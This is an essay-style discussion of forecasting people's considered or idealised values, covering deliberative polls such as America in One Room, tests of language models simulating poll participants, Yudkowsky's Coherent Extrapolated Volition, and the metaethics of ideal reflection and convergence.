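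*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. A common view among them was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Greater accuracy wouldn't change their minds, since they reject the moral claim behind substituted judgement, that decisions should follow what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues would keep human surrogates responsible for the final decision and generally let families ignore the prediction, which would also let families overrule what the patient wanted.

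Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested a use that avoids much of this. A predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still competent, and she could then correct it. The directive would be her own statement, and researchers could learn from her corrections where the predictor had gone wrong. But she would still be imagining the illness, and the approach would depend on people completing their directives. Decades of campaigns for ordinary advance directives have had limited success, and few people of 26 expect to need one.

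## Deliberative polls as a measure of considered opinion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. In the invented country, 43 per cent of adults said in an ordinary poll that eating meat is wrong. In a deliberative poll there, 58 per cent said so after a weekend of discussion.

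A deliberative poll usually has four steps:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee of people with differing views has checked for balance and accuracy.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold different views.
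4. They answer the same survey again, in private.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussion. Participants don't have to vote or reach agreement, which is meant to reduce the pressure to conform.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll held in Dallas in September 2019. NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States, and 523 of them stayed to the end. Another 844 people formed the control group. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

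The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that most divided Republicans from Democrats. Support for some of them changed enormously.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
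| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

These are among the largest changes. Averaged over all 26 proposals, the mean rating moved by about 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.7 among Democrats. A forecast that the weekend would change nothing would have been off by the same amounts.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' rating of Republicans on a 100-point scale rose from 19.5 to 32.6. To separate the effect of the weekend from anything else that happened that month, the researchers subtracted the change in the control group:

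effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

For Democrats this is 13.07 − (−0.69), or about 13.8 points. The figure for Republicans' feelings about Democrats is 14.9.

Fishkin and colleagues describe the changes in policy views as depolarisation, but the two parties did not move towards each other equally. On the published averages, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on 20 of the 26 proposals, while Democrats moved towards the Republicans' on only 11, though some of these movements are tiny. On immigration, Democrats mostly moved further from the Republicans' original position, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved more.

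The researchers also report that people in both parties who began at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. Those people couldn't have moved outward, because the scale ends there. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, and it still shows a significant effect on all 26.

### What remained a year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed the participants and the control group until after the 2020 election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved much of the way back, and the effect on their policy views relative to the control group seemed to have disappeared.

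In October 2020, when participants' policy views had largely reverted, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. That could explain their greater interest in the election, but it is less clear why it would favour one candidate so heavily.

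Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public. The poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards they forget things and return to their usual friends and news sources. This defence is reasonable if a government wants advice in September, but a forecast of considered opinion needs to specify a date, since an answer that is correct for Sunday afternoon may be wrong by the following July.

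### Where the organisers' values enter

The choice of topics can determine which way opinion appears to move. In Dallas, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four areas. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation can move people significantly in either direction, depending on the issues selected. People might therefore have concluded from a poll about taxes and wages that deliberation makes Americans more conservative, and from a poll about refugees that it makes them more liberal.

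To avoid picking topics to suit themselves, the organisers chose the five areas largely from an earlier survey of what the public wanted presidential candidates to discuss, and they took the proposals from politicians of both parties. They also had to decide who counted as the public. They sampled registered voters, so nobody in the room was an undocumented immigrant, although many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

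Choosing topics is more delicate when the organisers have something to sell. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere were partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to this if the user had to approve the final action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build agents at all. The two summaries also give no before-and-after figures, so a reader can't tell which of these views came from the deliberation and which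 an ordinary poll would have found.

Deciding what makes a briefing balanced is also a value judgement. A briefing on meat could give farmers and animal-rights campaigners equal space, or it could divide the space according to how many experts agree with each. The Dallas organisers had experts with opposing views check the material, which should catch obvious slant. But every participant got the same briefing, so the results can't show how much a different one would have changed them.

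Fishkin and colleagues cite two other experiments that separated the parts of the procedure, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. So the discussions and expert sessions seem to matter a great deal, and the choice of experts deserves at least as much attention as the briefing. At the 2025 forum, some of the people and organisations that vetted the briefing also supplied experts for the panels, so any blind spot they had could have affected both the briefing and the panels.

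Moderators in Dallas had instructions not to reveal their own views, and more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests there was little open pressure, but participants may not notice a moderator who lets one argument run longer than another. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy moderated by software, which limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak and intervened over uncivil language. Participants rated it at least as highly as human moderators. The views of the 962 participants changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Opinions can therefore change substantially without a human moderator, but because the topic differed from those in Dallas, the poll doesn't show whether human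 moderators would have got the same result. The 45-second limit might also favour arguments that are quick to make.

The make-up of each group could matter too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push like-minded people further in the direction they already lean, because they hear mostly one side's arguments and adjust their views to match each other's. Fishkin's design counters this with mixed groups, balanced material and private final answers, but random assignment doesn't guarantee a good mix in every group. About a quarter of the Dallas participants were Republicans, so if chance alone decided the groups, about one in eight groups of 13 would have had no more than one Republican. Being so outnumbered could help explain why Republicans moved more than Democrats, or they may have heard more good arguments that were new to them. The researchers could test this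 by comparing Republicans who were nearly alone in their group with those in groups with more Republicans.

### Considered opinion or the effect of a weekend

Critics can use this to argue that a deliberative poll measures what one procedure does to people rather than their considered opinion as such. Suppose two universities in the invented country each run a fair weekend of deliberation on eating meat. One invites a vet and a cattle farmer to answer questions, and the other invites a nutritionist and a former slaughterhouse worker. If the results are 58 and 49 per cent, neither is obviously what the country really thinks. Other methods differ even more. Citizens' juries usually have at most two dozen members and try to agree on a recommendation, while a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had about 160 members who met over successive weekends.

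Defenders usually reply that the result shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. *What I Learned from Listening to Americans Deliberate* (The American Interest, 2019) presents Fishkin's argument that a random sample stands in for a population that can't all gather in one place. Defenders can add that ordinary opinion also depends on conditions, such as which news channel people watch, and that an opinion formed after hearing both sides is a better guide to what people would think if they looked into the matter.

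That reply gives a good reason to prefer the weekend's answers for some purposes, but it doesn't show that all good conditions lead to the same answer. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concedes that researchers must keep questioning what counts as good conditions. Running the same poll several times with different briefing writers and experts would provide the most useful evidence. If the results hardly differed, the organisers could claim to have measured something more general than the effect of their own arrangements.

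The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different problem, about authority. If deliberation changes participants' minds, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the outcome and may not feel that it represents them. Defenders answer that the sample was drawn from the whole public, or that the rest of the public should have a chance to deliberate too. The first answer supports a prediction about what non-participants would have thought, but it doesn't explain why they should accept a view they don't hold. Letting a preference predictor decide for a patient raises much the same difficulty.

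*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views. The standard has some appeal, since a balanced discussion is a better model of influence than an advertisement. But a chatbot that shifted its users' opinions as the Dallas weekend did would reproduce the effects of the organisers' choices, including any mistakes.

### Can language models predict the result?

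*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, change their answers as the Dallas participants did. Each model played individual participants, described by party, age, income and ten other characteristics, and answered the survey questions first without briefing material in the prompt and then with it. The table shows the average change on five questions about people on the other side, such as whether they "just don't know enough". A positive number means hostility rose on the ten-point scale. The last column shows the distance from the human result, calculated from the paper's figures.

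| Who answered | Change | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that every model failed. A forecast of no change would have missed by only 0.21, and no model did better. The models' ranking depends on the scoring rule, because GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong but missed by less than the three models that got it right.

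The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the models received only a briefing, while the humans also had a weekend of discussion and expert sessions. If people who only read a briefing hardly change their minds, DeepSeek's near-zero change may be a good prediction of their response, even though the researchers count it as a failure to respond.

In another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile, over three times the change in human participants after a weekend of political deliberation. The researchers take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. The irrelevant articles can also serve as a control. Subtracting their effect changes Gemini's result from −1.36 to −0.61, so more than half of its apparent response to the briefing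 may have been unrelated to the briefing's content.

Question wording also made a large difference. The survey asked about "those people". Wali and Tayyab took this to mean the opposing party, but the 2024 paper by Fishkin's team describes such questions as being about people who strongly disagree with the respondent. Independents, who made up 200 of the 526 simulated participants, have no opposing party. When Wali and Tayyab left them out and named the party, Gemini's change shrank to −0.34, close to the human figure, although the humans had never answered that version of the question.

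### Naming the procedure

A forecaster can be right about the outcome of a named procedure. The forecast "At the end of this weekend, 34 per cent of Republicans will support admitting fewer refugees" can be definitively checked, provided the organisers fix the questions, briefing, experts, method of forming groups and date of the last survey beforehand. They should also state whether they will score the final percentage or the change relative to the control group. The forecast "On reflection, Republicans would oppose admitting fewer refugees" can't be checked in this way, nor can forecasts about unlimited reflection or Ghenis's world without scarcity.

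Testing even a well-specified forecast requires a large enough sample. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. If half the Colorado group supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, or more if people in the same discussion group influenced each other. Forecasts of 40 and 60 per cent could both be consistent with that result.

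The lab has also announced another forum on AI agents for 2026. If it published the questionnaire, the briefing and participants' first answers before the discussions began, people and language models could forecast the final answers. Their forecasts would have to beat a prediction that nobody changes their mind.

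## Coherent extrapolated volition and values after ideal reflection

The Dallas participants had a weekend, a briefing and some experts to question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they could learn and reflect without such limits. He was trying to decide what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any human. He didn't trust programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles, so he proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Such a machine would have to forecast people's idealised values.

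Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, which is box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what somebody would want after changes like learning where the diamond is. The full proposal imagines four changes.

- People know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
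- They think faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
- They have "grown up farther together". People's views develop through contact with others, so the machine shouldn't predict what each person would think alone in a padded cell.

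Yudkowsky describes three things that make a volition hard to act on. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If it were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

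"Coherent" means the machine acts only where many people's volitions agree. Yudkowsky would require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's volitions diverge, the machine should leave the options open. If their volitions are too chaotic to predict, it should stop rather than guess.

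The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately because he had mixed up a method for letting humanity choose its future with a description of a future he would like to live in. He decided that the machine should start with only the method. Tarleton's (2010) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a report that borrows Yudkowsky's title, presents the idea as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine.

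### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

Philosophers had already used imaginary, improved people to explain what values are. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong, roughly, if any ideal observer would disapprove of it. His ideal observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

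In two 1986 articles, Peter Railton gave a similar account of what is good for one person. He asked what a fully informed version of you, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want you to want in your actual situation. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

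In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith applied the approach to reasons for action, arguing that we have a reason to do what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. He expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation, and accepted that if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons.

All these theories make the improved person's response the standard of correctness. In a full-information theory, what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie determines what is good for him, whereas a doctor's informed opinion can be wrong, because the patient has the disease or doesn't regardless of what the doctor thinks. A forecaster who wants to know what is good for Lonnie therefore has to predict that preference, and the forecast has a ground truth only if there is a fact about what the informed Lonnie would want.

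### Three procedures and two forecasters

In the invented country, Anna and Ben forecast what share of adults would conclude, after ideal reflection, that people ought to give up meat. Anna says 45 per cent and Ben says 65. In this hypothetical, an evaluator can run three procedures and see exactly how each one ends.

- Study: everyone learns the relevant facts about farming, health and animal minds, and thinks alone for as long as they like. At the end, 40 per cent endorse giving up meat.
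- Discussion: they do all this and also argue with each other for years. The result is 55 per cent.
- Self-editing: they study, discuss, and lose the desires they wish they didn't have, such as a craving for bacon. The result is 70 per cent.

| Procedure | Result | Anna's miss | Ben's miss | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 40% | 5 points | 25 points | Anna |
| Discussion | 55% | 10 points | 10 points | Tie |
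| Self-editing | 70% | 25 points | 5 points | Ben |

Even with perfect measurements, the evaluator can't say whose forecast was closer, because Anna and Ben never said which procedure they meant. They may not disagree. If Anna meant Study and Ben meant Self-editing, each was off by only five points.

### How reflection could end in different places

The order in which people hear arguments could affect the values they end up with. Suppose that the twins Ida and Rosa know all the facts about farming, and that both find it plausible that it is wrong to cause suffering for pleasure and that there is nothing wrong with an ordinary Sunday roast. Given the facts, these claims conflict. Each twin accepts any plausible claim that doesn't conflict with what she already accepts. Ida hears the claim about suffering first and gives up the roast. Rosa hears the claim about the roast first and concludes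 that causing suffering for pleasure is sometimes fine.

The natural remedy is to let the twins revise their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Philosophers call this stable result reflective equilibrium. But the twins need to know how much weight to give a principle when it conflicts with a judgement they feel sure of. Someone who trusts simple principles will tend to side with Ida, while someone who trusts strong reactions to particular cases may side with Rosa.

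Full information may not be a single state that everybody could reach. Part of the relevant information is what it is like to live in a certain way, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could experience all the lives open to them without the experiences interfering with each other. A farmer who has never questioned his way of life experiences it differently from someone who remembers being a vegetarian in the city. Even if the idealised person forgot each life before starting the next and got all the memories back at the end, she would still have some particular temperament when she compared them. Connie Rosati made the related objection in 1995 that a person's character affects what she can take in and how it strikes her, so adding information to a fixed personality won't give her every point of view.

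Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices, or even a bird chirping outside their window, might change the destiny of the species. He also allows that different starting definitions of volition could lead to different stable ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't worry him, provided they all lead to "a Nice Place to Live". Someone building a machine might reasonably be content with any of several good outcomes. For a forecaster, though, each stable definition could give a different right answer, and deciding which outcomes are "nice" requires the value judgement that the procedure was supposed to make for us.

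### Choosing what counts as ideal

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what reason these theories have for idealising people at all. When we want to know the time, we trust someone with a working watch over someone who is guessing, because the watch makes her belief more likely to match the actual time. A philosopher who thinks that idealised responses create values can't give this kind of reason, because on her view there was no value beforehand for the responses to match. She could say that without idealisation her theory would imply that milk is good for Lonnie, but that looks like adjusting the theory to fit values we already accept.

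Sobel replied that people care about things as they really are. If Lonnie is wrong about what milk will do to him, he is partly craving a drink with effects that milk won't have, and correcting the mistake shows how he feels about milk itself. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again presses philosophers who explain values by our responses to justify favoring some responses over others.

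Sobel's reply seems right about Lonnie's milk and Fred's diamond. It works less well for Fred's hatred or for growing up together, because neither change has to involve correcting a mistake about what someone is choosing. Anyone who adds empathy, calm or years of discussion to the procedure needs a separate argument for each.

Another defence of idealisation compares values to colours. Whether a tomato is red may depend on how it looks to people, yet we ignore how it looks under an orange street lamp. A property can therefore depend on our responses while some conditions count for more than others, so idealisation isn't incoherent. But nearly everyone agrees that daylight and normal eyesight are the right conditions for judging colour, and there is no similar agreement about how to reflect on eating meat.

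Basing the procedure on facts alone, by giving people complete information and leaving the rest to them, would not solve the twins' problem. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains even with complete information, and Ida could not work out from any further fact about pigs how much to trust a principle.

She could instead let people choose how they want to reflect. Yudkowsky partly does this, since he wants the machine to extrapolate people's volitions as they would wish. But many people have no settled view on how to reflect, and others have views that would protect their mistakes. For example, a man might want to reflect by reading only his own party's newspaper. If his preference decides the procedure, he may never learn the facts that would change his mind about reading only that newspaper.

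Asking how people would want to reflect after they had reflected well is circular, because somebody has to define reflecting well. Requiring that people approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, since converts to a cult usually approve of how the cult converted them. In the invented country, people might be glad they went through whichever procedure they finished, whether it was Study, Discussion or Self-editing.

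A more practical approach is to take small steps. Ida could start with an improvement she already trusts, such as a good night's sleep or a book by someone who disagrees with her, and let her slightly wiser self choose the next. She then doesn't have to imagine a perfect version of herself, and sensible people probably reflect this way already. But early steps can influence later ones, so Ida and Rosa might still end up with different values.

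Combining many people's volitions requires further choices. Yudkowsky doesn't want a simple majority vote. He says a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the machine simply added up strengths, the minority would prevail only if each member's preference counted more than six times as much as a majority member's. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms argue in *The Pursuit of Happiness* that there is no objective common scale for this. When two people settle who gets the last biscuit, they reach a convention that could have been different. Correctly predicting which convention they reach wouldn't show that the outcome was right.

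Somebody also has to decide whose volitions count. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees later. He worries about infants, whose own volitions might not include growing into adults, and would leave that question to the majority too. He would start with a collective procedure because it could later hand decisions over to individuals, while an individual procedure could never be undone. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives pigs no say in the first round, which matters a good deal for a question about eating meat.

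### An adviser too strange to obey

A perfectly informed version of you might be so different from you that you would have no reason to listen to her. Rosati argued that such an adviser may lack authority, because an account of what is good for you should connect with what you can care about, and a transformed mind may have lost that connection. In Sobel's example, the adviser might regard your life as you would regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

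Railton's theory gives a partial answer, because his adviser is supposed to say what she would want if she were about to be in your position. So she wouldn't recommend difficult books just because she enjoys them. But she still judges your position by the standards of someone very unlike you, which is what worried Sobel.

Yudkowsky deals with strangeness mostly through distance. He thinks that in everyday life, nobody should claim to act on a friend's volition when the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. For the machine, he considers a safeguard called the Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that such a person might veto a better world. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and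 some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that.

So neither our horror at the idealised answer nor the idealised people's satisfaction with it shows whether it is right. The cult's converts are satisfied too. As with the patient preference predictor, a forecast can be accurate without having authority. Even if Ben forecast the result of Self-editing perfectly, a citizen could still ask why she should care what people without her appetites would say.

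In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of moral reflection, this person might no longer see any justification for putting a partner's interests above a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present on hearing this. An explanation might not help either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare giving one to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters.

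One response is to treat the idealised self as one adviser among several rather than as an authority. You might listen more carefully to a calmer, better-informed version of yourself than to one you can't understand, but you would make the final choice. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he says that there is probably no grand unifying theory of morality, and that people will have to find the answer "by making the decision". If he is right, someone who forecasts idealised values is partly predicting a choice that nobody has made yet. People forecast elections too, but they don't usually think that the winning party was the correct answer before anybody voted.

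### Who can call a forecast correct

All sides in metaethics can accept that Anna's forecast was closer for Study and Ben's was closer for Self-editing. They disagree about whether one forecaster can be right about "ideal reflection" when no procedure is specified.

| Position | What could single out one procedure | What follows for Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | It leads people to the moral truth more reliably than the others do. | One of them may simply be closer, even if nobody can tell which. |
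| Constructivism | A theory of what makes reasoning or agreement suitable. | The theory picks the winner. Constructivists with different theories may pick differently. |
| Subjectivism | Each person's own standards for reflecting. | The evaluator has to apply a different procedure to different people. |
| Expressivism | The speaker's approval of a way of reflecting. | Someone who says "Anna was right" is also endorsing Study. |
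| Error theory | Nothing, if "ideal" is supposed to mean objectively better. | Each forecast is correct or incorrect only for a named procedure. |

Subjectivists can produce a national figure by letting each person reflect in the way they favour. If a third of the country favoured each procedure, and their choice had nothing to do with their views on meat, the result would be 55 per cent and the forecasters would tie. If half favoured Study and a quarter favoured each of the others, the result would be about 51 per cent and Anna would win. Subjectivists who don't idealise can use an ordinary poll.

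Constructivists say openly that a procedure creates the answer, but they still have to defend their choice of procedure, and Enoch's question about the watch applies to them too. If a constructivist required everyone to agree, as Smith's theory does for rational people, none of the three results would pass.

Expressivists can report, as a matter of psychology, that 40 per cent would endorse giving up meat after Study. They can also call Study the right way to think and argue with anyone who prefers Self-editing. Error theorists can only make the psychological report.

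Realists have a different difficulty, because moral truth isn't a percentage. If people really ought to give up meat, a procedure that led everybody to the truth would end at 100 per cent, and Anna would miss by 55 points and Ben by 35. If they have no such duty, it would end at 0, and Anna would miss by 45 and Ben by 65. A realist can therefore think that Study, Discussion and Self-editing all leave a large part of the country mistaken. She can rank them by how many people they lead to the truth only if she already knows the truth about meat.

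Naming a procedure may not be enough for any of these positions if the result depends on chance. Suppose Discussion would end at 40 per cent in half of its possible runs and at 70 per cent in the other half, depending on who happened to speak first. There would then be no single figure that it would produce, though there could still be a fact about how likely each result is, and a forecaster could be right about that. This difficulty comes from the word "would", not from morality, so a realist and an error theorist face it equally.

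### Whether reflection would find the moral truth

Realists have the most to gain from ideal reflection, because for them it could be evidence of something further. The best-known challenge comes from Sharon Street's article on a "Darwinian dilemma" for realism (2006). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced our basic evaluative tendencies, such as caring for our own children and returning favours.
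2. If those tendencies have no connection with independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they pointed towards them. Reflection wouldn't fix this, because we test some value judgements against others, and the same influence has affected them all.
3. If there is a connection, the realist has to explain it. She might say that ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that caring for children helped people leave descendants whether or not it was morally right.

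Realists answer that a similar argument would undermine mathematics, which hardly anyone wants to give up. Enoch, a realist, suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection for survival would have pushed our judgements roughly in the right direction without anyone perceiving moral truths. Critics object that he relies on a value judgement to show that our value judgements are reliable. He does, but it's hard to see how anyone could defend a whole way of thinking without using some of it.

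Enoch's answer is only modestly reassuring for forecasting. It gives a realist some reason to trust reflection about survival, pain and cooperation, but much less reason to trust it about how we should treat pigs, since eating them helped our ancestors leave more descendants.

Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, in the way that water is H₂O. Street argues that another community's word for "good" might pick out a different property. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes her claim that "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" determines whose sense of the word is better. Two communities could then reflect perfectly, give different verdicts on meat, and both be correct in their own languages. A forecaster would have to say which community's word she was using, much as a relativist would. The paper adds that many realists have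 wanted more than this, and quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's remark that when we decide what to do, we must think as if some property conclusively settled the matter.

People might also find the truth and not care about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two views of moral belief. On one, believing that something is wrong always gives you some motive to avoid it, so people may prefer not to find out. On the other, you can sincerely believe it and have no such motive, so people may learn the truth and ignore it. In either case, a forecast could be right about what people would believe after reflection but wrong about what they would pursue.

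### The hope of convergence

Much of the difficulty would disappear if every reasonable procedure led to about the same result. If Study, Discussion and Self-editing had all finished between 54 and 56 per cent, Anna's forecast would have been off by about 10 points in each case, and nobody would need to argue about which procedure was ideal. The LessWrong Wiki lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal.

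There are some good reasons for optimism. People who disagree about euthanasia may really disagree about the effects of legalising it, and better evidence could bring them together. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would correct their mistakes if someone pointed them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, and could produce arguments that no human would have thought of.

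They still doubt that most people would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They argue that some of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals. Given much more power over the world, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

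Agreement can also come from pressure. Under pressure from the American government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that he had received a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their agreement with other Americans is real, but it is weak evidence of where free reflection would have led.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who start in the same spot. After 10 metres they are bound to be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have left them far apart. A simple model shows what this depends on. Two people start d metres apart and each take n steps of one metre in random directions. On average, the square of the distance between them becomes:

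D² = d² + 2n

Suppose two people start 10 metres apart and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. They will typically be about 17 metres apart after 100 steps each, and about 142 metres apart after 10,000. But if something moves both of them 1 per cent of the way towards the same tree before each step, the typical distance stays at about 10 metres however long they walk. Even a weak pull is enough to keep them close, so pointing out that reflection has random steps doesn't refute convergence. The dispute is about whether anything pulls people's values towards the same place as they reflect.

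Moral truth could lead people to the same values after reflection, if realism is correct and people can detect that truth. Without realism, convergence would have to come from shared human nature or from the rules of good reasoning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these leave too many questions unsettled. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

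These doubts are strongest for MacAskill and Moorhouse's question. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so on their view even small differences between utilitarians could be disastrous. A forecaster usually needs values to converge only on a specific yes-or-no question. The two utilitarians might fill distant galaxies with different kinds of brain and still agree that factory farming is wrong.

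People who already hold firm values can lose something by betting on convergence, the idea that all good reflection leads to one answer. Some people argue that we should make the bet because we lose by ignoring the answer if there is one, and lose nothing by reflecting if there isn't. This works for someone who has no firm view about meat. But a committed vegetarian who defers to a procedure and ends up eating bacon has lost something she cared about, and if there was no single answer, she gave it up for the result of one arbitrary route.

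A defender of idealised values can also accept some disagreement between procedures, just as some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. All three procedures in the invented country ended between 40 and 70 per cent, so a forecast of 5 per cent would have been badly wrong under any of them. If Anna had said only that more than a third of people would endorse giving up meat, she would have been right under all three. This assumes that the evaluator has excluded procedures such as brainwashing, which could produce any figure.

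People whose values never converge may still reach a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a future that fits common-sense morality and a minority are utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Someone who predicted this division would have correctly forecast what the society does after reflection, even though its members never came to share the same values.

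As with Schwitzgebel's "magnetic" values, convergence wouldn't prove that the answer was true. Humans might share a bias, or one idea might be so catchy that everybody who considers it gets stuck on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking whether aliens and AI systems would converge with us as well. Their agreement would be harder to explain by a shared human bias, though they might also get stuck on a sufficiently catchy idea.

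Nobody can observe the end of ideal reflection, but researchers could test whether people's views converge during the reflection they can observe. They could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in different orders, or to study alone rather than in groups, and question them again after a day, a month and a year. If 40 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another agreed with a view after a day, and 53 and 57 per cent did after a year, that would be some evidence that reflection leads people towards the same view. But the groups would also converge if people merely drifted back to their old opinions, as the Dallas participants largely did, so the researchers would have to keep the reflection going for the whole year.

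## Scoring forecasts when values differ or no answer can be observed

Nobody could say whether Anna or Ben was closer, because neither had named a procedure. Forecasters also argue about scores when everyone agrees on what happened, because they care more about avoiding some mistakes than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock encountered this problem while researching *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost 20 years and checked them against events.

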